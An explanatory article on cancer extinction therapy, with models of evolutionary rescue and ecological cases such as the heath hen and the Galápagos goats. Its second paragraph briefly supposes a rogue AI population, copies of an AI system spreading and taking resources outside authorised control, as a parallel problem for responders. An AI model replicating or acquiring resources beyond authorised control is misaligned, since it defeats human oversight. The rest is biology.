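# Extinction therapy: striking a depleted population a second time, in cancer and against rogue AI

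## What extinction therapy proposes

Extinction therapy is a proposed strategy for curing cancers that usually return after treatment. The doctor begins with the most effective treatment available, which greatly reduces the number of cancer cells without eliminating them (the first strike). The doctor then switches to a different treatment while the surviving cells are still few, before a scan could show a relapse (the second strike). Robert Gatenby, Jingsong Zhang and Joel Brown of the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida proposed the strategy in 2019, and other researchers also call it two-strike or multi-strike therapy. It is still a hypothesis. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Soyano, Brady-Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a primer that Gatenby co-wrote, describes its use in advanced breast cancer as unproven, with trials under way.

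The same question arises for a rogue AI population, meaning copies of an AI system that run, spread and obtain resources outside anyone's authorised control. One countermeasure might remove most of the copies and leave only those it cannot reach. Responders would have to decide whether to use every available measure at once or keep a different one for the survivors.

### Why cancers come back

Many metastatic cancers, those that have spread beyond the organ where they began, respond very well to the first drug. In metastatic prostate cancer, hormone therapy lowers PSA, a blood marker of the disease, to normal or undetectable levels in more than 90% of patients, according to Gatenby, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2020) in *Eradicating Metastatic Cancer and the Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of Anthropocene Extinctions*. They also report that chemotherapy clears all visible disease in over 90% of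 patients with one form of metastatic rhabdomyosarcoma, a childhood cancer of soft tissue. Nearly all of those tumours return within six to nine months, and the original drugs typically no longer work on them.

Breast cancer follows the same course more slowly. In hormone-sensitive metastatic cases, the disease worsens after a median of around 24 months on the standard first combination treatment, according to Soyano and colleagues. Median survival across all metastatic breast cancer was 3.2 years in the US analysis they cite.

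A cancer must contain several billion cells before a CT or MRI scan can show it, according to Medical Xpress's (2019) account of the Moffitt proposal. A patient with a clean scan may therefore have no cancer cells left, or a billion. Doctors normally continue the drug at the highest dose the patient can tolerate until the tumour visibly grows again, and only then try another. By that time the tumour contains billions of cells, nearly all descended from the ones that survived the first drug.

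### Evolutionary rescue

Biologists call this kind of recovery evolutionary rescue. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, define it as genetic adaptation that lets a population recover from environmental stress that would otherwise have wiped it out. The term comes from conservation, where rescue is the goal, whereas oncologists want to prevent it. Alexander and colleagues point out that the theory applies equally well when the goal is eradication.

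In extinction therapy, a variant counts as resistant only if its numbers grow under conditions in which the ordinary type declines; surviving longer than the ordinary type is not enough. Resistant variants that exist before the stress begins are called standing variation, and those that mutation produces afterwards are called *de novo* variation. Resistant variants may also grow more slowly than the ordinary type without the drug.

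A small numerical case shows how rescue works. Patil, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy*, start their model tumour with 1,000,000 cells sensitive to both of two drugs, 100 cells resistant only to the first drug and 100 resistant only to the second. Untreated sensitive cells divide at a rate of 1.0 per day and die at 0.1. Resistance halves the division rate, and each drug adds 2.0 to the death rate of any cell it can harm. Leave out crowding and new mutations for the moment. Under the first drug, the sensitive cells then change at 1.0 − 0.1 − 2.0 = −1.1 per day, and the cells resistant to that drug at 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4. Cells resistant only to the second drug get no protection from the first, and decline at −1.6. After *t* days the total is

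N(t) = 1,000,000 e^(−1.1t) + 100 e^(0.4t) + 100 e^(−1.6t).

| Day | Sensitive to both drugs | Resistant to the first drug | Resistant to the second drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000,200 |
| 3 | 36,900 | 330 | 1 | 37,200 |
| 7 | 450 | 1,640 | 0 | 2,100 |
| 12 | 2 | 12,150 | 0 | 12,150 |
| 23 | 0 | 990,000 | 0 | 990,000 |

The total number of cells falls by a factor of nearly 500 in a week, reaches a low of about 2,100 and is back near a million by day 23. These changes happen much faster than they would in a patient. *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* (Dabi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes this U-shaped curve as the hallmark of evolutionary rescue. The lowest point of the curve is called the nadir. Without the initial 100 resistant cells, the expected number of survivors would have dropped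 below one on day 13.

Real populations of *Pseudomonas* bacteria followed this curve under an otherwise lethal antibiotic in the experiment reported in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*. Larger populations recovered more often, and so did populations that the experimenters had made more diverse without making them larger, which suggests that size and diversity each contribute.

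The argument for a second strike rests mainly on the third and fourth columns of the table. On day 7, almost four-fifths of the surviving cells resist the first drug, so more of that drug will achieve very little. But the first drug has also wiped out the cells that could have resisted the second one.

### Three schedules on one curve

The example can now include mutation again, at Patil and colleagues' rate of 2.5 new resistant cells per million cells per day for each drug. If the doctor waits for visible relapse, say on day 23, about eight cells resistant to both drugs can be expected to arise while the population regrows and then shrinks again under the second drug. Any one of them could found a tumour that neither drug can treat. If the doctor instead changes drugs on day 7, the expected number of cells able to survive the second drug, from all sources, is about 0.02, because the drug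 is then used against about 2,000 cells instead of a million.

The third schedule is combination therapy, which gives both drugs from day 0. On these numbers it does better still. With both drugs at full strength, the expected number of doubly resistant cells is around 0.0003. The U-shaped curve alone therefore cannot justify giving the drugs in sequence. There must also be some reason why full-strength combination is unavailable or less effective than these numbers suggest. One possible reason is toxicity, since drugs that kill cancer cells also harm normal cells, and Patil and colleagues leave it out of their model. Another is cross-resistance, where a single trait protects against both drugs.

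Gatenby and colleagues compared all three schedules by simulation in 2020. Their model tumour could hold about 10,000 cells, whose resistance varied by degree, and the first drug killed about 90% of them. The second treatment, given once, removed 40% of the remaining cells regardless of resistance. The tumour recovered when this treatment came after a measurable relapse, but died out when it came as soon as the tumour dropped below the detection threshold. For the simultaneous schedule, they gave a weaker second treatment, a single 20% cut, at the very start. In 15 runs, this eliminated the tumour twice and delayed relapse nine times, but in the other four, relapse came earlier than with the first drug alone.

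This test is rather hard on combination therapy, because a large population soon recovers from a single 20% cut, whereas real combinations keep both drugs in the body over many cycles. Dabi and colleagues, including Gatenby and Brown, changed this in their newer model by applying each drug continuously. The 2020 runs are better evidence about waiting, because the same 40% cut failed in one case and succeeded in the other, and only its timing differed.

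Competitive release is part of what goes wrong during the wait in that simulation. Sensitive cells normally crowd out the slower-growing resistant ones. Once the drug removes the sensitive cells, the resistant cells have the space and nutrients to themselves. Soyano and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how far competitive release determines resistance in an individual patient's breast cancer.

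### The proposal of 2019 and its extension

The argument first appeared in a February 2019 preprint, *Eradicating Metastatic Cancer and the Evolutionary Dynamics of Extinction*. In the journal version, published that summer as *First Strike–Second Strike Strategies in Metastatic Cancer*, Gatenby, Zhang and Brown (2019) proposed that several drugs that cannot cure alone might cure in sequence. They thought the obstacle in many metastatic cancers may be poor tactics more than a lack of good drugs. They based their approach on how single species usually go extinct, using the heath hen of North America as an example, and saw a precedent in the treatment of childhood leukaemia.

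Gatenby and his co-authors named two departures from common practice. The doctor has to change treatment while the first one is still working very well, and has to treat a patient with no visible tumour, when no current scan can show whether the new drug is doing anything. Both go against ordinary clinical caution, because a patient who feels well and has clean scans receives another toxic drug. The only evidence that the patient needs it is how earlier patients fared. They confine the idea to cancers that respond strongly at first and then almost always return, presumably because few of those patients would take the second drug unnecessarily.

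Accounts differ on whether "change treatment" means stopping the first drug. In a news account by ecancer, the doctor stops it once remission is achieved. Patil and colleagues and Dabi and colleagues stop it the moment the second drug begins. The 2020 simulations keep it going, as do Gatenby, Zhang and Brown in their prostate cancer example. After hormone therapy has shrunk the tumour as far as it can, they would continue it and add twelve weeks of abiraterone, a newer hormone drug, and then six cycles of the chemotherapy drug docetaxel as a third strike. Stopping the first drug can let any cells still sensitive to it regrow unless the second drug kills them, while continuing it exposes the patient to the side effects of both. All versions introduce a new mechanism of attack near the population's low point.

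The common description of the switch as coming "before resistance develops" is similarly loose. Soyano and colleagues use it to argue that if the attempt at a cure fails, the doctor can return to the earlier drugs, because the tumour never became resistant to them. That is hardly true in the numerical case above, where most cells at the nadir already resist the first drug. Gatenby, Zhang and Brown themselves assume that once PSA has returned to normal, the only remaining cells will be resistant. The switch comes before resistant cells are *numerous*, which is enough for the second strike but makes the earlier drugs a less reliable fallback.

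The 2020 paper replaced the general pattern of species loss with human-caused extinctions, including the deliberate removal of feral goats from the Galápagos Islands. It also added the simulations, from which Gatenby and colleagues concluded that the second strike could come even before the nadir, while the tumour is still shrinking. Patil and colleagues trace the name "extinction therapy" to a 2020 paper by Gatenby and Brown. According to a later paper, *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, each strike should last long enough to take effect and end before resistance to it can evolve. *Feasibility of an Evolutionary Tumor Board for Generating Novel Personalized Therapeutic Strategies* (2023) raises the possibility that a sequence that fails to cure could still prolong life by shrinking the tumour more than any single drug would.

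### Where the idea came from

Gatenby, Zhang and Brown credit the language of strikes to the palaeontologist David Raup, citing his book *Extinction* (1991). Raup also used the heath hen as an example, with hunting as the first strike and disease as the second, according to the Los Angeles Times review *Clues to Extinction of the Species* (1991). He argued that widespread species are hard to kill, and that the stresses that finish them off must be outside their normal experience and too rare for natural selection to have prepared them. Applied to cancer, his argument suggests that the second strike should be one that the cells surviving the first have not been selected to withstand.

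Changing drugs to outpace resistance predates extinction therapy. By the end of the 1970s, Goldie and Coldman had proposed that a larger tumour is more likely to contain at least one resistant cell, and they concluded, according to *Therapy's Shadow*, that shrinking a tumour also reduces its variety. In 1982, with Gudauskas, they published a rationale for alternating chemotherapies that do not share a resistance mechanism. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* describes their mathematical proof that, when drugs are too toxic to give together, alternating them rapidly gives the best chance of cure because it keeps each resistant subpopulation small. This earlier work already contains much of extinction therapy. Gatenby and his co-authors added the idea of timing the change to the population's collapse, and the expectation that a very small population is fragile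 for reasons beyond its lack of resistant cells.

That expectation came from ecology. Gatenby and colleagues credit two earlier groups, one led by Korolev and one by Walther, with noting that eradicating a cancer resembles the extinction of a natural population. Walther's co-author Carlo Maley and his collaborators focused on extinctions of single species, because a cancer treatment must also destroy one population and spare its neighbours. ASU News, in *Learning from extinction*, describes the pattern they drew on as a long "press" of continuous stress followed by an abrupt "pulse" from which the weakened species cannot recover.

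### Four kinds of second strike

A second strike can involve more than one treatment, and it doesn't have to be another cell-killing drug. Gatenby and colleagues sort the candidates into four kinds, based on the ways a small animal population can die out.

Habitat perturbations damage the surroundings the cells depend on. For cancer, Gatenby, Zhang and Brown give the example of angiogenesis inhibitors, drugs that stop a tumour from growing new blood vessels. After hormone therapy for prostate cancer, microscopy shows small clusters of surviving cells scattered through large areas of dead tissue. They suggest that such clusters may at first be too small to stimulate the growth of their own blood supply.

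Demographic perturbations directly raise the death rate or lower the birth rate. For rhabdomyosarcoma, the 2020 paper proposes vinorelbine, a chemotherapy drug that typically produces only a partial response in relapsed tumours, and describes a planned trial that would give it either alongside the initial chemotherapy or as soon as visible disease has gone. Immunotherapy serves as the introduced predator, directing the patient's immune cells against the cancer. The fourth kind, restraints on foraging, interferes with how cells obtain nutrients, for example by disrupting amino acid transport into the cell. This suggestion is the most speculative of the four, and Gatenby and colleagues say only that it may be possible.

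Several of these treatments do poorly against large tumours. Gatenby, Zhang and Brown acknowledge, for example, that immunotherapy and angiogenesis inhibitors are not very effective against bulky prostate cancer. Regulators mostly approve cancer drugs on trials in patients with measurable and usually advanced disease, so a drug that could kill the last few thousand cells but barely shrinks a large tumour would fail. Gatenby and colleagues therefore want researchers to re-examine drugs that disappointed in late-stage trials. The simulations assume that such drugs would work against a small remnant, because they give the second treatment a fixed kill rate, and this still has to be tested in patients.

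## The human-caused extinctions it was modelled on

Gatenby and his co-authors rely mainly on two cases. The heath hen, a North American grouse, died out in 1932 despite long efforts to save it. Conservationists deliberately eradicated feral goats from several of the Galápagos Islands. In both cases, according to Gatenby and colleagues, a first blow left a small, fragmented population, and different blows then wiped it out. Ornithologists and park staff documented the two cases closely. Their accounts agree with the cancer papers in outline but differ on details that matter for timing a treatment.

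### The heath hen

The heath hen once bred from Massachusetts to Virginia. *The Life and Death of the Heath Hen* (Kamm, 2015) recounts that hunters had wiped it out on the mainland by 1870. The last known population lived on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts. Rarity made the hunting worse for a time, because collectors wanted the eggs and skins of a vanishing bird, and a poacher could sell a skin for $30 when the fine was $20. Massachusetts later closed the hunting season, raised the fine to $100 and set aside 1,600 acres as a reserve.

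The 2019 paper by Gatenby and colleagues puts the heath hen's low point at 50 birds in 1870, followed by a recovery to about 2,000 by 1915. The recovery is real, but the paper seems to date the low point almost forty years too early. All About Birds' *Can We Learn From the History of the Heath Hen?* dates the count of 50 to 1908. Kamm's figures, which come from naturalists of the time, also place the low point in the early 1900s.

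| Year | Heath hens on Martha's Vineyard | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 120–200 | Last known population |
| 1897 | None found by one hunter with dogs | Fire three years earlier |
| 1907 | Fewer than 80 | Another fire, then the reserve |
| 1916 | Nearly 2,000 | Fire in May, goshawks the next winter |
| 1917 | Fewer than 100 | |
| 1920 | Over 400 | Cold, wet springs and disease follow |
| 1928 | 1 | No young birds for several years |
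| 1932 | 0 | Last sighting in March |

The estimated speed of the recovery depends on when the population was at its lowest. Growth from 50 birds to 2,000 between 1870 and 1915 would mean 8 or 9% a year, whereas the same growth between 1908 and 1915 means nearly 70% a year. The population could therefore grow very quickly from its lowest point once people protected it.

The fire of May 1916 swept across the interior of the island in a gale, killing many birds and leaving the others without food or cover. Goshawks took many of the survivors that winter. In the 2019 paper, Gatenby and his co-authors describe the final blows as small disturbances that would not have mattered to the original population. No single fire could have burned the whole range from Massachusetts to Virginia. But on the island, the catastrophe killed more than nine in ten birds. It also came when their numbers were at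 a peak, whereas extinction therapy calls for the second strike when the population is at its lowest.

An earlier fire, in 1894, comes closer to what the therapy requires, because it hit a population of 200 at most. A sportsman who had flushed a hundred birds the previous autumn could not find five after the fire. Yet the population survived, and 22 years later it had grown to nearly 2,000. People had also released western prairie chickens in the area during the 1890s, which may have helped. After the collapse of 1917, the population recovered again, more than quadrupling in three years.

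The bird's range never recovered. In Kamm's opinion, confinement to one island doomed the heath hen more effectively than hunters could have, because a single fire or a few bad springs could affect every bird. Conservationists tried to start a new colony on Long Island and to breed birds in captivity, but both attempts failed and left fewer birds in the wild. The cancer papers also count loss of range and diversity as part of the damage done by a first strike. A metastatic cancer differs in that its surviving cells may be scattered through the body, where no local accident could reach them all, though a drug in the bloodstream might.

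The final decline had several causes, and their relative importance is uncertain. Cold, wet breeding seasons killed chicks. In 1923 a male tested positive for blackhead, a poultry disease, and the reserve's manager had been letting geese forage on the same fields. The ornithologist Alfred Gross suspected that the fires had killed mostly females, because they stayed on their nests, and that the surplus males then harassed the remaining hens. Raup's argument that the final stress must be unfamiliar fits the disease better than the fires because, according to Revive & Restore's *About the Heath Hen*, the bird needed wildfires to keep its habitat open.

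The heath hen's extinction is among the best recorded. Observers took a census every year from 1908, and Gross wrote in 1930 that ornithologists had never before studied a species in its normal surroundings "down to the very last individual". Biodiversity Heritage Library's *The Last Heath Hen, and Other News From the Collecting Net* (2021) reproduces the passage.

### The Galápagos goats

According to the 2020 cancer paper, sharpshooters in trucks and helicopters killed about 90% of the goats. The survivors learned to escape into the forests and began to breed, so rangers turned to a new method, the Judas goat, which eliminated the population in 2005.

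Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011) describe the method in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands*. The team captures a goat, sterilises it, fits a radio collar and releases it. Goats are sociable, so it goes looking for others. Hunters follow the signal, shoot the other goats and leave the collared one alive to repeat the search. Some of the females, which the team called Mata Hari goats, also received hormone implants that kept them in heat.

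Project Isabela, which the Galápagos National Park and the Charles Darwin Foundation launched in 1997, tackled three islands in a planned order. According to Galápagos Conservancy's *Project Isabela*, the smallest, Pinta, was a training ground from 1999. Santiago became a second, larger trial in 2001, and northern Isabela, the main objective, followed in 2004. Work on Santiago began before the helicopters arrived, so hunters on the ground, with dogs, killed most of the goats there. On Isabela most of the shooting was from the air. Carrion and colleagues give these totals, with costs in 2009 US dollars:

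| | Santiago | Isabela |
|---|---|---|
| Ground hunting | 66,213 goats (83%) | 2,637 goats (4%) |
| Aerial hunting | 12,192 (15%) | 55,657 (89%) |
| Judas goat operations | 1,174 (1%) | 4,524 (7%) |
| Total | 79,579 | 62,818 |
| Cost | $6.4 million | $4.1 million |
| Cost per goat | $81 | $65 |

On both islands, mass hunting came first and Judas goats were used mainly afterwards. This order seems to have been planned, since the rangers had the Judas goat method ready before they began on the larger islands. Biologists had described the method by 1988, and *Eradication of feral goats Capra hircus from Pinta Island, Galápagos, Ecuador* (Campbell, Donlan and colleagues, 2004) reports that the team released 28 Judas goats on Pinta in 1999 and 2000. On Isabela, the rangers switched methods in January 2005, when goats had become scarce across the whole island. Within each hunting block, the aerial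 crews' rule was to keep shooting until the kill rate dropped below five goats an hour.

The stages also overlapped. Galápagos Conservancy dates the first Judas releases on Isabela to the end of 2004, while the main aerial phase continued until May 2005. Ground hunters worked mostly in dense vegetation, where helicopters often did poorly. Helicopter hunting remained useful, contrary to the 2020 paper's claim that it became futile. On Isabela, crews tracked the Judas goats entirely by helicopter, and almost a quarter of the goats they shot during these operations were not with a Judas goat. The Judas goats gave the hunters a new way to find animals, which they then killed as before. The closest medical equivalent might be a treatment that exposes hidden cancer cells to an existing drug.

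The survivors also acquired their resistance differently. Carrion and colleagues report that the goats quickly became wary, often hiding in bushes, caves and lava tunnels. They learned this from being hunted, whereas resistance in the cancer argument is mainly inherited and often exists before treatment. Hunters could limit the learning by letting as few animals as possible escape. On Pinta they brought in Judas goats from other islands, because trying to capture local ones might have alarmed the rest. According to Hughes (2012), in *Galápagos Monday*, Santiago's hunters had a zero-escape policy and treated every goat, from the first, as if it were the last on the island.

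The last animals took a disproportionate share of the effort. On Santiago, most goats cost between $10 and $100 each to remove, but the final ones cost more than $10,000. Cruz, Carrion and colleagues (2009), in *Bio-Economics of Large-Scale Eradication of Feral Goats From Santiago Island, Galápagos*, put the cost of removing the last 1,000, just over 1% of all the goats, at $2.0 million, about a third of the roughly $6.1 million total. Those goats also took about a third of the time. Checking that none remained cost another $467,064.

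These costs help explain why hunters used helicopters first and Judas goats later. *Feral goat eradications on islands*, a 2005 review by Campbell and Donlan, found helicopters very effective against dense populations in open country, and Judas goats good at locating the few that remain. On San Clemente Island in California, trapping and helicopter shooting failed to finish off a population of more than 29,000, and Judas goats led hunters to the last 263. A radio collar adds very little when thousands of goats are in plain view. This reason for the order would apply even if no goat had ever learned to hide. It applies to extinction therapy only if some cancer treatments work better against a few cells than against many. Gatenby and colleagues hope this is true of drugs that disappointed in advanced disease.

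### Depleted populations that survived

Every species that died out gradually was rare before it disappeared. Studying only extinct species therefore cannot show how often rare species die out, because it leaves out those that became rare and survived. The heath hen, which later died out, would have counted as a survivor in 1916.

There are other examples in the Galápagos. The mangrove finch survives with 60 to 80 birds and fewer than 15 breeding pairs, according to the Charles Darwin Foundation's *A new Galapagos Atlas that covers 68 species* (2026). Observers had not recorded the Galápagos rail, a small ground bird, on Floreana since the late 1980s, but it reappeared there as the vegetation recovered. Hughes reports that the rail's numbers on Santiago rose more than tenfold after the goats were gone. *Scalesia atractyloides*, a tree that botanists had feared extinct, also recovered quickly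 on Santiago.

In these two recoveries, people had removed the cause of the decline. A cancer gets similar relief when treatment stops with a drug that was still killing some of its cells, so the examples are most relevant to versions of extinction therapy that end the first treatment when switching to the second. They are less relevant where the first drug continues and the second follows without a gap.

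Pinta's goats show what can happen when the pressure merely weakens. Goats arrived there around 1959 and numbered at least 20,000 by 1971. Hunters reported killing 41,390 between 1971 and 1979, though Campbell and colleagues suspect the hunters inflated the figure. Visits then became irregular. Officials wrongly declared the island free of goats in 1985 and again in 1990, relying on hunters' word that none remained. A better-trained team arrived in 1999 and killed another 65. A small remnant had survived for well over a decade without recovering its former numbers.

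Campbell and colleagues believe that the goats would probably have been gone much earlier if managers had monitored the island and increased their effort, instead of reducing it, when goats became rare. Pinta supports striking a population at its lowest point better than either of the cases does as the cancer papers tell them. The revised campaign combined a new method, Judas goats, which were critical for locating the last animals, with more skilful hunting on the ground.

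Most recorded eradications succeed. The Million Trees blog post *Eradication* reports that a peer-reviewed 2022 review of 1,550 attempts against invasive vertebrates found a success rate of 88% overall, 96% for hoofed animals and 73% for mice. Howald, Donlan and colleagues (2007) counted 332 successful rodent eradications, 35 failures and 20 with unknown results. These figures probably overstate the chances of a typical attempt. Campbell and colleagues note that most eradication efforts go unpublished, and managers presumably prefer islands where they expect to succeed, whereas oncologists cannot choose their patients' tumours.

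### What eradication requires

Pest managers usually look for three conditions before they attempt an eradication: their methods must put every animal at risk, they must remove animals faster than the population can replace them at every density, and no new animals can enter from outside. Landcare Research, a New Zealand environmental institute, includes the first two among the critical rules a project must satisfy before it can proceed. The conditions come from work on vertebrates and may need adapting for other organisms. *Criteria to help evaluate and guide attempts to eradicate terrestrial arthropod pests* reports that advisers to a successful butterfly eradication in New Zealand found a similar list useful but not entirely suited to arthropods.

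None of the three conditions requires a sequence. Landcare Research gives the example of poison bait dropped from the air, a single method that can eliminate rodents in one application because it can put all of them at risk. Killing the last hoofed animals often requires a change of method. A goat in a lava tunnel is safe from a helicopter, much as a resistant cancer cell is safe from the first drug. A second drug could put that cell at risk whether the doctor gave it later or from the start.

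Killing animals faster than they breed becomes harder as they become scarce, because hunters spend more hours on each kill while the survivors can go on breeding. On Pinta, hunters reported killing about twice as many goats in the 1970s as the minimum estimate of the population in 1971, which suggests that births replaced many of the goats they shot.

The most persistent problem in the Galápagos has been goats coming back. They first reached northern Isabela in the 1970s by crossing about 12 kilometres of rough lava from the south of the island. Since 2000, people have returned goats to cleared islands at least nine times. Fishermen and boat crews wanted food, and some used the goats as a weapon in disputes with the national park over fishing permits. Finding and removing six goats that reappeared on Santiago in 2009 cost $32,393. As of 2011, goats also remained on Santa Cruz, San Cristóbal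 and southern Isabela, so the elimination that the 2020 cancer paper dates to 2005 applied to only part of the archipelago.

Managers have to clear very large islands one area at a time, and animals can move back into cleared areas. Landcare Research's *Eradicating invasive species on big inhabited islands* concludes that this risk probably determines how long a campaign can take. The equivalent in a patient would be cancer cells spreading from a site the drugs didn't reach, and a long gap between treatments would give them more time to spread.

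Eradicators can search an island again to check whether any animals are left. A year after the last kill on Santiago, hunters and dogs covered the entire island and found only Judas goats. Doctors can't search a patient's body as thoroughly. A clean scan doesn't prove a cure, just as the hunters' reports from Pinta didn't prove that the island was free of goats.

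## Why small populations die out more easily

The heath hen recovered from fewer than 100 birds after 1917, then declined from more than 400 to extinction, so population size alone did not determine whether it survived. Gatenby and colleagues give three reasons why a small cancer population should be fragile: random variation in births and deaths, the loss of benefits cells get from having others nearby, and reduced variety among the survivors. Their 2020 paper largely treats these as one effect, but the three effects begin at very different population sizes, and only the loss of variety requires the second strike to differ from the first.

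### Demographic chance

Cells that divide more often than they die can still disappear through bad luck. Suppose that each cell divides at rate *b* and dies at a lower rate *d*, independently of the others. The next thing to happen to it is death with probability d/(b + d), or division with probability b/(b + d). Let *q* be the probability that the cell and all its descendants eventually die out. After a division there are two cells, and both of their lines have to fail, which happens with probability q². Therefore

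q = d/(b + d) + q² × b/(b + d).

Rearranging gives (q − 1)(bq − d) = 0, so q is either 1 or d/b. The smaller value is correct, because the probability of having died out by a given time starts at zero and rises only as far as the first solution it reaches. With *n* cells, all *n* lines must die out, so the probability of extinction is (d/b)^n. If the death rate equals or exceeds the birth rate, extinction is eventually certain, however many cells there are.

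| Birth and death rates per day | Net growth per day | 1 cell | 3 cells | 10 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.00001% | practically 0 |
| 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 22% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |

Patil and colleagues give their resistant cells the rates in the top row. At those rates, three cells die out by chance only 0.8% of the time. In the numerical example, about 1,640 cells resisted the first drug on day 7, near the low point. The probability that they would all die out by chance has more than 1,100 zeros after the decimal point. Larger groups are at risk only if they barely grow, as in the bottom row, where ten cells die out about 35% of the time.

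A small population's chance of dying out depends on its turnover, meaning how fast its cells divide and die, as well as on its net growth rate. Cells with a division rate of 1.0 and a death rate of 0.6 multiply as fast as cells with rates of 0.5 and 0.1, but three cells of the first kind are far more likely to die out than three of the second because they die more often. Patil and colleagues found that faster turnover at the same net growth rate makes a cure more likely. Turnover also varies within a single tumour. Gatenby and colleagues show stained samples from two regions of one breast cancer, with separate markers for dividing and dying cells. If those rates persisted, the cancer would die out in one region and grow rapidly in the other.

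Chance matters more in determining whether any cell resists the second drug. Patil and colleagues assume that the number of cells able to rescue the tumour follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events. If the average number is *m*, the probability that none of them founds a lasting line is e^(−m(1 − d/b)). For an average of one cell, a birth rate (b) of 0.5 and a death rate (d) of 0.1, this probability is 45%. In 37% of such tumours no resistant cell exists, and only 8% have resistant cells that all die out by chance.

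Gatenby and colleagues also expect fragmentation to help, since each isolated group of cells may die out by chance. But splitting up a population makes extinction more likely only if isolated cells grow less well, or if some accident can destroy a whole cluster. Without either effect, at a division rate of 1.0 and a death rate of 0.9, one cluster of ten cells dies out 35% of the time, but ten such clusters all die out 0.003% of the time, the same as for 100 cells in one place.

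The formula also assumes that individuals live and die independently. Shared accidents, like the heath hen's fires, can threaten hundreds of birds in a way that individual bad luck cannot. For cancer cells in a patient, the shared accident is usually the treatment.

### Allee effects

In many species, individuals do worse when there are few others around. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who co-wrote a 1932 study of how goldfish in groups protect one another against colloidal silver. Animals may need others for mating, defence or feeding. Cancer cells do not need mates, but *When effective anticancer therapies are, in fact, destabilizing* (Thomas, Dujon and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible advantages of being numerous. A larger group of cancer cells may attract new blood vessels, hold off the immune system or acidify its surroundings, which helps it to invade.

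A weak Allee effect slows growth at low numbers, but growth stays positive. A strong one makes growth negative below some threshold, so that a population under that size shrinks by itself. The 2020 paper includes both kinds in one equation for the growth rate per cell:

growth per cell = g × (1 − N/K) × (1 − (A + a)/(N + a)) − D.

Here *g* is the maximum growth rate and *N* is the number of cells. The factor 1 − N/K slows growth as the tumour approaches *K*, the largest size its surroundings can support. The next factor represents the Allee effect, where *A* sets the threshold and *a* sets the shape of the curve. *D* is the rate at which treatment kills cells.

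The Allee factor simplifies to (N − A)/(N + a), which is negative whenever N is below A. Gatenby and colleagues set A to 15 and a to 0 in some simulations, which gives a threshold of 15 cells in a tumour that can hold 10,000. In others they set A to −3 and a to 100. No population can fall below −3 cells, so growth without treatment is then always positive. The Allee factor leaves these shares of the maximum growth rate:

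| Cells | A = −3, a = 100 (no threshold) | A = 15, a = 0 (threshold of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | −200% |
| 15 | 16% | 0% |
| 30 | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 52% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

The weak version hinders a remnant of 100 cells more than the strong version does, even though it has no threshold.

Treatment can also create a threshold where none existed. With a weak Allee effect and a maximum growth rate of 0.9 per day, a drug that kills cells at 0.3 per day shrinks a full-sized tumour of 10,000 cells only to about 6,600, where it stays. Under the same drug, a remnant of fewer than about 46 cells dies out because it grows too slowly to replace the cells it loses. Without the Allee effect, a small remnant would still grow at 0.6 per day during treatment. So a drug that disappoints against large tumours might still eliminate a small one, as Gatenby and colleagues hope.

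How much an Allee effect helps depends heavily on the equation used to model it. *Allee Effect and Oncolytic Virotherapy* gives the form that modellers most often use for a strong effect. Growth per cell is r(1 − N/K)(N/K − A/K), where r is a growth constant, N is the number of cells, K is the maximum and A is the threshold. With the same threshold of 15 and maximum of 10,000, 100 cells would grow at about 3% of their peak rate per cell under this equation, compared with about 90% under the 2020 equation. Experiments therefore need to establish both whether a threshold exists and how far above it growth remains slow.

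### Tests in cancer cells

No scan can follow a tumour of a few dozen cells, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory dishes. For *Cancer cell population growth kinetics at low densities* (2019), Johnson, Howard and colleagues placed small, counted numbers of BT-474 breast cancer cells in separate wells with plenty of space and nutrients. They photographed the wells every four hours for nearly two weeks.

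| Cells at the start | Average growth rate per hour | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0067 | 104 hours |
| 4 | 0.0075 | 93 hours |
| 10 | 0.0081 | 85 hours |
| 512 | 0.0112 | 62 hours |
| 1,024 | 0.0115 | 60 hours |

Chance can produce a similar pattern, since populations that die out lower the average growth of small groups. To tell the two explanations apart, Johnson and colleagues fitted seven models to both the average and the spread of the growth curves. A weak Allee effect, in which cells divide less often when there are few of them, fitted much better than constant birth and death rates, and better than a strong Allee effect.

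The measured effect fades quickly as cells multiply. The best-fitting equation has the same form as the 2020 paper's, with A at about −3.2 and a at about 7.5. Under this equation, two cells grow at 54% of the maximum rate, ten at 75% and 100 at 96%. Under the weak version of the effect in the 2020 simulations, 100 cells grow at only 52%. The comparison is rough because the simulated tumour has 10,000 cells and represents one with billions.

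Johnson and colleagues also removed wells in which the cells had died off or failed to grow. A threshold would produce those outcomes, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting one. The experiment covered only one cell line. They expect the effect to be stronger in the body, where growth factors and nutrients are scarcer.

Later work found large differences between cancers. Brix, Samaga and colleagues (2020), in *The clonogenic assay*, tested 50 cancer cell lines by spreading single cells in dishes and counting how many grew into colonies of at least 50 cells. If cells grew independently, twice as many cells would give twice as many colonies. In 28 of the lines, the number of colonies increased clearly faster than that. For the breast cancer line BT20, doubling the cells more than quadrupled the colonies.

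The cause seems to be substances that the cells release. In the lines that cooperated most, fewer cells formed colonies when a larger volume of liquid diluted these substances. When Brix and colleagues added liquid from a crowded BT20 culture, the disadvantage of the larger volume disappeared. Another breast cancer line, MDA-MB231, grew equally well whether its cells were sparse or dense and did not benefit from such liquid. This experiment is closely relevant to relapse because it measures how often a lone cell can start a new colony. It suggests that isolation would handicap surviving cells in some patients and make little difference in others.

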